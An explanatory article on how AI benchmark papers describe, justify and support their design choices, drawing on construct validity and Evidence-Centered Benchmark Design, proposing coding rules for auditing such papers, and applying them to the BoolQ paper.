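# Describing versus justifying design choices in AI benchmark papers

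## What a benchmark paper can say about its design choices

An AI benchmark is a set of test items with a scoring method, which researchers use to measure and compare AI systems. Its developers usually publish a paper describing their design choices, meaning the decisions that shape the score, such as which data to use, how to put the questions to the systems and how to turn the answers into a score. A paper can describe a design choice without giving a reason for it, and it can give a reason without offering evidence that the reason is true. A long and exact description of a choice can look like an argument for it, so it helps to distinguish between description, reasons and evidence.

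### Benchmarks and capabilities

GSM8K is a collection of grade-school math word problems. A system writes a short answer to each problem, and a program awards a point if the answer exactly matches the reference answer. Researchers treat the total as a measure of multi-step mathematical reasoning. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to define a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent a "phenomenon". The metric is the rule that turns responses into a score. The phenomenon is the ability or trait of interest, here called a capability; other writers call it a construct or a concept.

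Nobody can observe a capability directly. In GSM8K, an observer sees text and infers reasoning ability from it. *The Benchmark Trap*, a 2026 paper on power and injustice in AI evaluations, contrasts benchmarks with rulers and scales because benchmarks indirectly measure abstract constructs that have no definite metric. A single response is therefore only a piece of evidence. In an example from *ECBD* (Liu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024), a language model detects the grammatical error in "their going to the mall". This is some evidence that the model has grammatical knowledge, but not proof, since the model could have seen that sentence before.

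Inferring a capability from a score can fail when the score also depends on something else. For instance, if a benchmark requires answers in a strict format, a system that reasons well may lose points for formatting errors. The inference can also fail when the items leave out part of the capability. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score does not predict how a system will do with larger numbers.

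### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about the capability that people say it measures. The idea comes from psychology, where testers wanted to measure traits, such as personality, that they could not verify directly. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) recounts how Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl formalized the idea, and applies it to AI.

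The most widely used definition of validity comes from the American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education, which have published joint guidance on testing since 1966. The 2014 edition of their *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* defines validity as the degree to which "evidence and theory support the interpretations of test scores for ...". Under this definition, validity applies to a particular interpretation of a score for a particular purpose, not to the test itself. A good score on a reading benchmark might support the claim that a system finds facts in short encyclopedia passages without supporting the claim that it can summarize contracts for a law firm.

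Shepard (2016), a researcher in education, defends the definition because it treats interpretation and use as one idea instead of a sequence of steps. Some measurement theorists object to this and hold that what a score means is a separate question from whether anyone should act on it. The dispute matters less to a reader of benchmark papers than one might expect, because on either view the authors must commit to an interpretation of the score before they can give reasons for their design choices.

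### One choice, written four ways

Suppose a team builds a benchmark to measure how well AI systems understand short passages. Each item is a passage and a question, and the system writes its answer in its own words. The team decides to score answers by exact match. Its paper could present that decision in any of the following ways. All the numbers are invented.

| Level | What the authors write |
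|---|---|
| Described | "An answer earns 1 if it is identical to the reference answer once we put both in lower case, and 0 otherwise." |
| Justified by convention | "We use exact match, the standard metric for question answering." |
| Justified by the capability | "We use exact match because every question asks for a name, date or number in the passage. A system that has understood the passage has only one short answer to give, and a system that has not will rarely hit on it." |
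| Supported by evidence | "To check this, two readers judged 500 answers from five systems without seeing the scores. Exact match agreed with them on 484. The other 16 were correct answers in different wording, and no system had more than four of them." |

The description is useful because it lets another team reproduce the score. More detail, such as whether the program strips punctuation or ignores "the", would improve the description but would not justify the design choice.

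An appeal to convention describes what other papers do. The description is probably accurate, since Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of the 445 benchmarks they reviewed used exact match for at least part of their scoring. Following the convention also makes new results easier to compare with old ones, but that doesn't show that exact match helps to measure understanding. Liu and colleagues point out that a method earlier authors justified well may still not suit a new setting, such as one where the capability is defined differently. Exact match may have worked in an older benchmark whose answers were all single words, but it may do badly in a new one that asks why a character left home. The cited paper may contain a good argument for the method, but the reader then has to find it and judge alone whether it applies to the new benchmark.

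The reason that refers to the capability is useful because it could turn out to be false. It names a property of the items and predicts how systems will behave, so a critic knows what to check. For example, if the reference answer is "12 April 1912" and a system writes "April 12, 1912", the system scores 0 even though it understood the passage. Such errors can also place a weaker reader above a stronger one. Suppose one system understands 80% of the passages and always copies the wording of the text, while another understands 85% and rewords one in ten of its correct answers. If neither earns points by luck, the first scores 80% and the second scores 0.85 × 0.9 = 76.5%.

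In the last version, the authors test that prediction. They check answers that exact match might have marked wrongly, and whether the mistakes fall on some systems more than others, which would distort the ranking. Other evidence could be sound but irrelevant. For example, running the scoring program twice and getting the same total would show that the score is repeatable, but not whether it reflects understanding. Relevant evidence may also give only partial support. Five hundred answers from five systems don't show what would happen with a sixth system that tends to answer in full sentences.

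### Where the levels come from

The three levels of describing, justifying and supporting came to AI from educational testing, where examiners face the same problem with students. In *On the Structure of Educational Assessments*, Mislevy, Steinberg and Almond (2003) start from the fact that a test records what students say, do or make in a few circumstances, while the examiner wants to know what they can do more generally. Their framework, evidence-centered design, treats the inference from that record to general ability as an argument that designers should work out before they write the test.

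Mislevy and Riconscente (2005), in *Evidence-Centered Assessment Design*, describe the parts of such an argument using terms from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. The claim is what the examiner wants to conclude, and the data are the observations. A warrant is the general reason for taking such data as evidence for such a claim, and backing is the support for the warrant. In their example, a student named Sue has answered a set of subtraction problems, some of which require borrowing or borrowing across zeros. The claim is about which of these operations Sue has mastered, and the data are her answers and the structure of each problem. The warrant is the theory that students tend to solve problems whose operations they have mastered, and the backing comes from classroom experience and research on cognition. The argument can also include alternative explanations. In their courtroom example,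 a witness saw the defendant in a red car soon after a red car was stolen, but a friend might have lent the defendant a different red car.

Liu and colleagues applied evidence-centered design to AI as Evidence-Centered Benchmark Design (ECBD). They do not use Toulmin's terms, but justifying a choice corresponds closely to supplying a warrant, and supporting it to supplying backing. Describing a choice only tells the reader how the data came about.

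Describing, justifying and supporting are "three required actions" for every part of the design in ECBD. To justify a choice, designers form a hypothesis about how it helps that part of the benchmark serve its purpose. To support the choice, they gather evidence on the hypothesis. Liu and colleagues accept a wide range of evidence, including theoretical evidence, such as scholarly work that defines a capability, and empirical evidence, such as an experiment that correlates benchmark scores with a trusted measure of the same thing. The evidence may also count against the choice, and a designer who reports this still meets the framework's requirements.

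### Intended use and the five modules

Designers must first settle the benchmark's intended use, which covers the systems they want to test, who will use the results, and how those users should interpret and act on them. A hospital deciding whether to deploy a program that summarizes medical records needs a different benchmark from a linguist comparing language models with people. Liu and colleagues warn that designers who don't state a use risk choosing whatever is convenient or common. They then divide the design itself into five modules, each with a counterpart in the educational framework. The counterparts are called "models", but Liu and colleagues changed the term because in AI a model is usually the system being tested.

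In the capability module, designers define the capability and connect it to the intended use. This module corresponds to the student model, where examiners specify what they want to know about the student. For the invented reading benchmark, designers would have to decide whether "understanding" covers only facts that the passage states or also conclusions that a reader must draw. Questions about names, dates and numbers fit the narrow definition much better, so choosing the broad one makes exact match harder to justify. Designers also need evidence that their definition is well grounded. They could, for example, survey experts and future users about which qualities matter to them.

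The content module contains the pool of available test items. It replaces the task model, which Liu and colleagues also renamed because AI researchers use "task" for a whole category of problems, such as question answering. Each item should provide evidence about the capability, but a plausible-looking item can fail to do so. For example, Su Lin Blodgett and others found that one item in a stereotyping benchmark is the statement that Afghanistan borders Pakistan and that most people there are Muslim. The statement is true, so a language model's preference for it is not evidence that the model produces harmful stereotypes. A reading benchmark would have a similar flaw if a system could answer a question from general knowledge without the passage.

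Examiners have to keep test conditions from distorting results, as can happen when instructions vary from one teacher to the next or some students find the font hard to read. Liu and colleagues cite a presentation model for this purpose, whereas Mislevy and Riconscente deal with instructions and materials under the task model. The counterpart in ECBD is the adaptation module, which covers the wording of the prompt, any worked examples in it, and any fine-tuning (additional training for the task). Some language models respond badly to certain prompt formats, so a low score may reflect the format instead of the capability. In the exact-match example, an instruction to answer in as few words as possible would make exact match easier to defend, provided that all the systems follow it about equally well.

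In both frameworks, "assembly" means selecting the items that the test-taker faces. An examiner with 100 questions and time for 20 must choose which to use and decide whether 20 are enough. Using every item is easiest for a benchmark, but running large AI systems costs money, so designers often take a subset. One drawback of a subset, sampling error, is simple to calculate. If the items are a random and independent sample and a system gets a proportion *p* of them right, the standard error of its score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) for *n* items. At 80% correct, this is 4 percentage points with 100 items and about 1.3 points with 1,000, so a team that wants to distinguish two systems that differ by two points cannot justify the smaller subset. As part of assembly, designers must also make sure that the subset contains enough items for every capability of interest, which the formula does not cover.

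The evidence module, like the evidence model in education, has two components. Extraction turns each response into a piece of evidence, usually a number, for example by exact match. Accumulation, or aggregation, combines the pieces into a final score, most often by averaging. Even averaging rests on an assumption. According to Mislevy and Riconscente, a plain or weighted total suffices when the items contribute relatively independent evidence about the same proficiency. Five questions about one passage may not meet that condition, because a system that misreads the passage is likely to miss all five. Designers can check whether the condition holds in their own data, and the result would be evidence for or against averaging.

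### Three benchmarks, and the people who use the scores

Liu and colleagues tried out their framework on the papers that introduced three benchmarks, using a worksheet of 20 questions. BoolQ (2019) is a dataset of yes/no questions that real users had asked. SuperGLUE (2019) combines eight existing datasets into a more rigorous test of general language understanding than its predecessor, GLUE. HELM (2022), short for Holistic Evaluation of Language Models, covered 15 existing datasets when its paper appeared and scores systems on several qualities besides accuracy. SuperGLUE and HELM both reuse BoolQ, but for different purposes, so a reason that held for the original dataset does not necessarily hold for them. Liu and colleagues found that the three papers described their design choices more than they justified them, and rarely gave evidence.

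Few of the people who rely on benchmark scores helped design the benchmarks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes these users in its requests for comment on draft guidance. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (NIST, January 2026) is addressed to technical staff at organizations that develop, deploy or independently evaluate AI systems. It lists business decision-makers and procurement specialists among the readers of the resulting reports. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST, 2026) adds researchers. Government agencies use scores to judge danger as well as quality. In October 2026, the company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark that should help agencies determine the risks of AI models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

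These readers need the reasons because their own purpose may differ from the designers'. A procurement specialist who knows only that a benchmark uses exact match cannot tell whether a low score should count against a product. One who knows that the designers chose it for questions with a single short answer can see that a low score has little bearing on a product that writes explanations. *More than Marketing* (2024), a study of how practitioners in research, product development and policy use benchmarks, reports that a low score could stop the deployment of a model, while a high score did not guarantee it. A metric that marks correct answers wrong may therefore rule out a good system before anyone has tried it on the actual work.

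## Choosing the documents and writing the coding rules

Liu and colleagues found that three benchmark papers described their design choices more than they justified them. That finding depended on which papers the team read, which other documents they excluded, and what they counted as a justification. Anyone who checks papers this way has to make the same decisions and should write them down before starting. Someone who sets the rules while reading can easily choose ones that favor the expected result.

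### Which papers to read

Researchers who read a few influential papers closely can follow a design choice from one paper to the next. Liu and colleagues could trace BoolQ into SuperGLUE and HELM and ask whether each new use had its own reason. A count across hundreds of papers would probably miss that. But three papers cannot show how common a problem is. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that these papers are unlikely to cover the range of possible designs, and that they did not look at dynamic benchmarks, which create new test items instead of relying on existing data.

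Picking papers from several areas doesn't solve this. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) scored eight influential papers against eight principles of good evidence. The papers came from four areas of alignment research, which aims to keep the behavior of AI systems compatible with human values. But Navaie chose them by hand and presents the scoring only as a test of whether people can use the scoring rules.

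To estimate how common a practice is, an auditor needs a list of the whole population and a random sample from it. Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues (2026), in *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction*, did this for experiments that use machine learning to predict which parts of a program contain bugs. Their search of Scopus, a database of academic publications, returned 7,375 articles from 2019 to 2023. They read each year's articles in random order until 20 met their criteria. They went through 469 articles, rejected 354 as irrelevant and 14 as unavailable, and kept 101. From the share they kept, they estimated that about 1,585 of the 7,375 were relevant.

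A random sample has a margin of error that can be calculated. About 45% of the 101 papers used formal statistical inference. The 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(0.45 × 0.55/101), or 10 percentage points, so the share in the whole population is probably between 35% and 55%. Destefanis and colleagues write that every article had an equal chance of selection, but taking 20 from each year guarantees this only if each year has the same number of relevant articles. Otherwise, articles from years with fewer relevant articles are overrepresented, and the auditor should weight each year by its number of relevant articles before giving an overall percentage.

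A small sample leaves room for doubt even when the result is zero. In a separate pilot, Navaie read ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent check of its central claim, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0 to 27.8%.

Reading every paper in a narrow population avoids sampling error. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) treats its 31 papers on AI safety benchmarks as a census, because no others qualified during the study period. Its percentages are exact for those papers, but they depend on the definition of a qualifying paper and don't describe other kinds of benchmarks, such as mathematics benchmarks. Bean and colleagues also defined a population and reviewed 445 papers from major conferences.

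Whatever the population, the auditor should fix the search before seeing the results. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) studied papers that compare AI systems by having another AI system judge their answers. Anand registered five search queries before reading any paper, found 628 papers and drew 320 of them with a fixed random seed, so another person can repeat the draw. Only 227 of the 320 contained a comparison of the right kind, so an auditor who needs 200 usable papers has to draw many more.

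Papers from one organization may also share habits, so ten papers from one laboratory that all call a metric "standard" are weaker evidence about the field than ten from ten different laboratories. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026), a study of test items that leak into training data, used two coders to check what 41 documents disclosed. Seven organizations had produced 21 of those documents, so the study reports the number of organizations alongside the number of documents for every rate.

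### Which documents to accept as sources

Authors sometimes explain a choice in a code repository, on a website or in a blog post but not in the paper. Liu and colleagues used only the papers. They list this as a limitation, but point out that it let them examine what benchmark creators report. An auditor who uses the same method can conclude that a paper omits a reason, though its authors may still have had one.

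Adding other sources makes the search for reasons more complete but the comparison between papers less even. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* reports that 87% of its benchmark papers had accessible repositories. An auditor who also reads repositories has a second place to find reasons for those papers, but not for the other 13%.

The sources also have to be available in full. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, read papers together with their repositories. They report that for OSWorld and MLE-bench, the repository's README contained more of the relevant details than the paper. But the web versions of these two papers had failed to load, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi had scored them from the abstract and the repository. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the papers lacked the details. An auditor who can't get the full text of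 a paper should find another copy or exclude the paper, because recording "no reason given" would imply that the auditor had read the paper and found no reason.

Navaie defines the record as the main manuscript, its appendices and supplements, and anything linked in the paper. Coders may not guess at other addresses or assume that a well-known team did something properly. "Available on request" does not count unless the paper includes instructions for getting access. Bean and colleagues were stricter on one point. Their reviewers had to decide from the paper alone whether a dataset came with extra information, such as difficulty levels.

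When auditing justification, it is probably best to code the paper and its appendices first and the linked sources second, in separate columns. The first column shows reporting practice, and the second shows how many of the gaps a diligent reader could fill. Since authors can change a repository, the auditor should note its version and the date. A reason that first appeared two years after the paper may be a good one, but it might be a reply to a critic and not something that guided the design.

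### The ECBD worksheet

Liu and colleagues wrote their worksheet for several kinds of user, including creators of new benchmarks and outside analysts, so it begins with the sources used and the user's connection to the benchmark. Both matter because creators can supply reasons from memory that they never published.

The first two of the 20 questions are about intended use. In the other 18, the user describes, justifies and supports each of six components: capability, content, adaptation, assembly, extraction and accumulation (the last two form the evidence module). The "justify" questions follow the purposes of the modules, but the user should also consider whether the systems could possess the capability at all.

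Coders can misread the assembly questions. The "describe" question covers both the number of items and the factors behind that number. If a paper uses 1,000 items because more would cost too much, that reason answers the "describe" question but not the "justify" question, which is whether 1,000 items are enough.

The other difficulty is that the worksheet uses "support" in two senses. In the introduction, it means evidence for the hypothesis that the authors gave as their justification, but the individual questions are about evidence for the choice itself. Suppose a paper reports that its metric agrees with human judges but never gives a reason for using the metric. This evidence counts under the individual questions but not under the introduction's definition, because there is no hypothesis to support. It seems fairer to count the evidence and leave the justification blank, since that records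 what the authors wrote.

For each worksheet, one author read the benchmark's paper, then reread it while answering the questions. At least two other authors then checked the answers while reading the paper. The group resolved ambiguities and inconsistencies through discussion. Some concerned the phrasing of the questions, and others concerned how to answer them from the paper. This is a good way to catch overlooked passages, but because the later readers had seen the first reader's answers, it cannot show whether they would have reached the same answers alone. Liu and colleagues accept that they may have missed or misread passages, and they posted the completed worksheets online.

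They also say that the worksheet is not a checklist and that nobody has to answer every question perfectly. Its answers are free text, so an auditor who wants to count justified choices has to add a codebook, which is a set of codes and rules for assigning them.

Those rules will need testing. Moghadasi and Ghaderi began without a written codebook and found by the fourth paper that they needed one. For *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026), two coders recorded, among other things, how researchers justified each part of a task they gave to a language model. When a case challenged the codebook, the main coder brought it to the whole team and then updated the rules. Each update can make earlier codes wrong, so the auditor should recode the papers it affects. It is also better to practice on a paper outside the audit, as Navaie's coders did. Destefanis and colleagues kept their training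 paper in the sample, so they had 101 papers instead of 100. One paper hardly changes their percentages, but rules developed on a paper are likely to fit it unusually well.

### What counts as a reason

A passage should count as a justification only if it explains how the choice helps to measure the capability. "We use multiple-choice questions because a program can score them" contains the word "because", but it doesn't count, since the reason it gives is convenience. "We use multiple-choice questions because we want to measure recognition, not recall" is a justification, even if someone might dispute it. The coder decides only whether the passage gives such a reason, not whether the reason is good, because otherwise the count would depend on the coder's opinion of the benchmark.

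In the grid at the end of this section, R stands for a reason tied to the capability. Other kinds of passage need their own codes.

**Convention (C).** Liu and colleagues found that authors who explained their metrics often did so only by calling them "standard" or "default", or by mentioning prior work. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) advises reviewers to expect a justification for each metric and benchmark, and warns that wide use does not make either valid or appropriate. *Benchmark Contamination* is more lenient, giving "standard settings" without a reference a 1 on its scale of 0 to 2. That makes sense for an audit of disclosure, because the phrase gives the reader some idea of the settings. In an audit of justification, a middle score would suggest half an argument about the capability, when the phrase contains none.

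Citing convention should therefore not count as a justification, but it should get a different code from giving no reason. A team that followed an earlier paper can often supply the missing justification by checking whether that paper's argument applies to the new benchmark, while a team that gave no reason has to start from the beginning. If a team says it kept an old metric so that new results stay comparable with old ones, the code is still C, with a note.

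**Cost and convenience (P, for practical).** A practical reason is often an honest and sufficient explanation of a team's choice. It becomes a justification when the team also states how the saving affects the measurement. "We could afford only 1,000 items" is P. "We could afford only 1,000 items, which keeps the standard error below 1.6 percentage points" is R, because it addresses whether the evidence is sufficient. Similarly, Bean and colleagues' codebook has a separate category for convenience sampling, in which researchers take items from datasets that are easy to obtain.

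**A bare citation**, as in "we score summaries with ROUGE-2 [14]", gets a 0 for justification. The cited paper may have introduced the metric, used it earlier or studied its accuracy. The coder cannot tell which without opening it, and even then would have to guess why it was cited. The code would be C if the sentence said "following [14]", and R if it said that the metric tracks human ratings of content. In the R case, the coder should open the cited paper, because an actual comparison with human ratings would also count as support.

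**An implied reason (I).** Coders mark a passage I when it implies a reason without stating it, and they do not count it as a justification. For example, Liu and colleagues observe that the SuperGLUE paper introduces abilities such as causal reasoning but leaves their connection to general language understanding implied. Most readers could fill in the connection, but they might do so differently. An expert coder will also find more implied reasons than a novice in the same paper.

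The code **N/A** marks a choice that does not apply, and it should be rare. A benchmark with only one long task and a single pass-or-fail result has nothing to aggregate, so all three aggregation cells are N/A. N/A does not fit a benchmark that lets users adapt their systems as they like, because leaving the method open is itself a design choice, and it makes scores harder to compare.

Overusing N/A raises a paper's score, because coders normally drop N/A cells from the denominator. For example, Moghadasi and Ghaderi coded the paper on SWE-bench, which tests whether AI systems can fix real software problems, and looked for a description of the software that connects a model to its tools. The paper tested models without such software, so they could have chosen N/A. They chose "absent" because the paper did describe a procedure for testing models. Its average score was 0.20, but would have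 been 0.25 with N/A.

Using 0 too freely also distorts the results. *Benchmark Contamination* says in one coding note that a 0 "would measure benchmark authorship instead of disclosure". For example, a company that reports scores on another team's benchmark did not write the items, so a low code for explaining them would reflect who wrote the benchmark.

One component can contain several choices. If a paper uses four metrics and justifies only one, a single code for the component would hide either the three missing justifications or the one given, so each metric should have its own line. The auditor has to decide how to split components before coding, because the split changes the total number of choices and therefore every percentage.

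### Yes/no codes, three-point scales and quotations

Yes/no codes are the easiest to count. Destefanis and colleagues used 27 of them to assess whether another team could reproduce an experiment, including separate questions on whether the authors identified a dataset, described it and made it available. They concede that borderline cases involve some subjectivity, but argue that using two reviewers and 27 items reduces the problem. Narrow questions probably help too, since "does the paper name the dataset?" leaves less room for disagreement than "is the dataset well documented?"

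A yes/no code can still mislead readers who do not know its threshold. In Navaie's pilot, nine of the ten papers got a "yes" for discussing remaining risks or uncertainty. Navaie calls this a deliberately low bar, since a substantive section on limitations was enough. The audit of eight papers had a stricter criterion for uncertainty, and every group of papers averaged zero on it. The two studies covered different papers, but much of the contrast surely comes from the criteria. In an audit of benchmark papers, the coding rules will likewise produce part of the reporting gap if a brief mention counts as "described" but only a full argument counts as "justified". A fair standard for description is that another team could repeat the choice. A paper that gives the number of items but not how the authors selected them would fail this standard.

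Three-point scales allow for partial answers. Moghadasi and Ghaderi used 0 for absent, 0.5 for partial and 1 for disclosed, while Navaie used 0, 1 and 2 for similar levels. These scales work well when a criterion has parts, such as a benchmark's version and number of items, but less well for justifications. Half a point could stand for an appeal to convention, an implied reason, or an argument that covers one metric out of two. An average of 0.5 across ten papers could mean that all ten called their metric standard, or that five gave a full argument and five gave none.

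The middle of the scale is also hard to apply consistently. The SWE-bench and AgentBench papers both state that the models always chose the most probable next word, and neither names the software that ran the openly available models. Moghadasi and Ghaderi gave SWE-bench 0.5 for this group of settings, citing the missing software, and gave AgentBench 1. They describe the AgentBench score as borderline and explain that the AgentBench paper is more explicit about other settings. Even so, a reader who saw only the scores would think the two papers differ more than they do.

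Requiring coders to quote the paper makes such cases visible. In Anand's audit, the coder, a language model, had to quote the paper word for word or answer "not stated", and could not infer anything. Bean and colleagues asked their reviewers to copy the paper's definition of the capability if possible and to summarize it otherwise. Coders still have to assign a code, but a quotation lets another person check it quickly. It also discourages coders from relying on a vague memory that the paper explained something.

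A quotation can be accurate but irrelevant. A single quotation may also miss part of an argument that runs over several pages, so the coder should be free to quote more than one passage. A 0 records an absence, which can't be quoted, so for each 0 the coder should list the sections and appendices searched.

For justification, named categories with mandatory quotations are more informative than a three-point scale. An auditor who needs a percentage can convert them to yes/no codes by counting R as "yes" and everything else except N/A as "no". The categories still need examples. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), a guide to coding texts with language models, recommends concrete examples and counterexamples for every point on a scale, and human coders need them just as much.

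### What to do when a passage is ambiguous

Some passages will fit two codes however carefully the auditor words the rules. Under Navaie's codebook, the coder assigns the lower score and records the ambiguity if the evidence for a criterion is ambiguous, missing or impossible to verify from the permitted sources. The coder chooses 1 over 0 only if there is substantive evidence beyond generic prose, and 2 over 1 only if the paper explicitly meets the higher criterion.

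The rule makes coding more consistent and stops authors from earning credit with vague language. However, descriptions are usually plain while reasons are often vague, so the rule lowers the count of justified choices more than the count of described ones. This widens the gap the auditor is looking for.

The auditor should mark every ambiguous code and report the result with and without counting those passages as justifications. Suppose that 90 of 100 papers describe their metric, 20 clearly justify it and another 15 might. The gap between describing and justifying is 90 − 20 = 70 percentage points if only the clear cases count, and 90 − 35 = 55 if the ambiguous ones count too. If a conclusion holds at both figures, it doesn't depend on how the ambiguous passages are coded. If it holds only at 70, the auditor should say so.

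### The coding grid

The grid below has one row for each component and one column for each level, with the number of the corresponding worksheet question. Above it, the coder records the paper and its version, the sources, the date, and the intended use from questions 1 and 2. A component with several choices gets several rows.

| Component | Described | Justified | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Q3: | Q4: | Q5: |
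| Content | Q6: | Q7: | Q8: |
| Adaptation | Q9: | Q10: | Q11: |
| Assembly | Q12: | Q13: | Q14: |
| Evidence extraction | Q15: | Q16: | Q17: |
| Evidence accumulation (aggregation) | Q18: | Q19: | Q20: |

The "described" and "supported" columns take yes, no or N/A. The "justified" column takes R, C, P, I, 0 or N/A. Each entry includes either a quotation with its page number or a list of the sections searched. An entry also gets a question mark if the passage is ambiguous. The sentences in the next table are invented.

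| Sentence in the paper | Cell and code | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "We report accuracy, the standard metric for this task." | Extraction, justified: C | It appeals only to earlier practice. |
| "We score summaries with ROUGE-2 [14]." | Extraction, justified: 0 | The citation could have several purposes, and the authors give no reason. |
| "We test 1,000 items per dataset to limit costs." | Assembly, justified: P | Cost explains the number but not whether it is enough. |
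| "The second dataset contains 500 questions on causal reasoning." (in a benchmark of language understanding) | Content, justified: I | Readers have to supply the link between causal reasoning and language understanding. |
| "We removed very long passages to improve quality." | Content, justified: I? | "Quality" might refer to how well the items measure reading, but the authors don't say so. The coder takes the lower code and marks the doubt. |
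| "Users may prompt or fine-tune their systems as they wish." | Adaptation, described: yes; justified: 0 | Leaving the method open is a choice, so N/A would be wrong. |
| "We average the eight scores to get a single number for ranking." | Aggregation, justified: P | It explains why the authors want one number, but not why an equal average reflects the capability. |
| "We weight all eight skills equally because our definition treats them as equally important." | Aggregation, justified: R; supported: no | It ties the weights to the capability, but the sentence offers no evidence for the definition. |
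| "We leave a comparison with human judges to future work." | Extraction, supported: no | The authors recognize the need for evidence but do not provide any. |

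## Applying the rules to the BoolQ and SuperGLUE papers

BoolQ and SuperGLUE both date from 2019, when researchers usually tested a language model by training it further on examples of a task and then scoring it on unseen examples. SuperGLUE includes BoolQ, so a coder can compare how one team explains its own dataset with how another team explains reusing it. Coding both papers with the grid also lets the coder check Liu and colleagues' findings passage by passage.

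### How the BoolQ authors collected their questions

*BoolQ* (Clark, Lee and colleagues, 2019) aims to test whether a system can work out what is true or false from a text, including things the text does not state. For example, a sentence saying that Hanna Huyskova won a gold medal for Belarus in freestyle skiing implies that Belarus is a country and that the United States did not win that event. Earlier tests of this skill relied on people writing statements for systems to check against a passage. Clark and colleagues argue that statements written on request tend to need only shallow reasoning, so they used questions from people who wanted to know the answer.

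The questions in BoolQ came from anonymized Google searches. A program selected searches that were long enough, began with one of 13 words, such as "did", "is" or "can", and had a Wikipedia page among the first five results. An annotator decided whether the question was clear and factual before seeing the page, then looked for a passage that answered it and marked the answer "yes" or "no". This produced about 13,000 questions. BoolQ also includes 3,000 from Natural Questions, an earlier dataset that used the same method.

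In one item, the question is whether France has a Prime Minister and a President. The passage says only that certain decisions depend on one or the other, so the reader has to infer that both exist.

### Reasons and evidence in the BoolQ paper

The argument for using real questions is a reason tied to the capability (code R), because it predicts that the items will require inference. BoolQ checks this by sorting questions by the reasoning they require. For 38.7% of them, the passage states the answer in different words. The rest require more, such as drawing a conclusion from an example (11.8%), using knowledge of the world (8.5%) or noticing that the passage would have mentioned something if it were true (6.6%).

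This is evidence for the choice of questions, but BoolQ doesn't report how many questions were sorted or whether two people would have sorted them the same way. The smallest sample that fits all six percentages is 212, with 82 questions in the largest group. If that was a random sample, the margin of error on that group's 38.7% is about 7 percentage points, so most of the questions would still need more than matching words. However, BoolQ has no comparable breakdown of questions written on request, and it relies on three earlier studies for the claim that those are easier.

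The BoolQ paper also tests whether BERT, a Google language model that was among the strongest of its time, could answer without the question or without the passage. Always answering "yes" scores 62.2% on the development set, which researchers use to check their work before the final test. BERT scored 64.5% with only the question, 66.7% with only the passage, and 76.9% with both. The questions alone therefore gave BERT few clues. A larger model that has stored more facts might do much better without the passage, for instance on whether there is a dollar bill higher than a 100, so this result may not hold for current systems.

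A third check concerned the answer key. Three authors labeled 110 items and agreed on an answer to each. The annotators' answers matched theirs on 90%. Of the other 11 items, six were debatable and the annotator was wrong on five. BoolQ treats this agreement as high enough to use a single annotator per item, which allowed a larger dataset.

The paper's 90% "human accuracy" comes from this check, which also limits what a high score can mean. Systems earn points for matching the annotators, so a system that read every passage exactly as the three authors did would score only about 90%, give or take 6 points. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a doubtful label. The question is whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. The passage calls shower gel an acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the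 labeled answer is "yes".

On the test set, always answering "yes" scored 62.3%, and a small model trained only on BoolQ scored 67.5%. BERT scored 76.7%, or 80.4% if it first trained on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labeled by whether one sentence implies or contradicts the other. These scores show that the test was hard in 2019, but many wrong answers in the key would also make a test hard. Comparing types of training is more informative. On the development set, the small model averaged 69.6% without extra training, 71.3% after training on 364,000 pairs of possible paraphrases, and 75.6% after training on 392,000 MultiNLI pairs. We would expect the larger gain from MultiNLI if BoolQ required inference more than matching words, though the two collections also differ in other ways.

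Clark and colleagues do not give a reason for using accuracy, so the coder does not record one, even though it is easy to think of one, since "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers.

Liu and colleagues found only brief mentions of how the BoolQ questions were split into training, development and test sets, which is nearly right. The BoolQ paper gives the sizes of the sets and one rule, which is that questions from Natural Questions always go into the training set. It doesn't explain the rule or say whether the remaining questions were divided at random. This is too little to count as a description, so the code is "no".

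The next table is the completed grid for BoolQ. Numbers in parentheses are sections of the paper, and "nothing found" means that no numbered section contains a suitable passage.

| Design choice | Described | Justified | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: inference from text | Yes: "what facts can be inferred to be true or false from text" (1) | R: "directly related to the practical end-task of answering user yes/no questions" (1) | No: nothing found |
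| Content: real questions | Yes: "anonymized, aggregated queries to the Google search engine" (3.1) | R: "human annotators need to apply a wide range of inferential abilities" (1) | Yes: "Less than 40% of the examples can be solved by detecting paraphrases" (3.5) |
| Content: one passage, not the whole page | Yes: "pair each question with the selected passage" (3.1) | R: "This helps reduce ambiguity" (3.1) | No: nothing found |
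| Adaptation: rules for later users | No: nothing found | 0: nothing found | No: nothing found |
| Assembly: choice of test items | No: "ensuring questions from NQ are always in the train set" (3.1) | 0: nothing found | No: nothing found |
| Extraction: one annotator per answer | Yes: "we elected to use singly-annotated examples" (3.3) | R: "Since the agreement was sufficiently high" (3.3) | Yes: "the answer annotations reached 90% accuracy" (3.3) |
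| Extraction: right or wrong | Yes: "return 'yes' or 'no' as output" (1) | 0: nothing found | No: nothing found |
| Aggregation: share of correct answers | Yes: "80.4% accuracy" (abstract) | 0: nothing found | No: nothing found |

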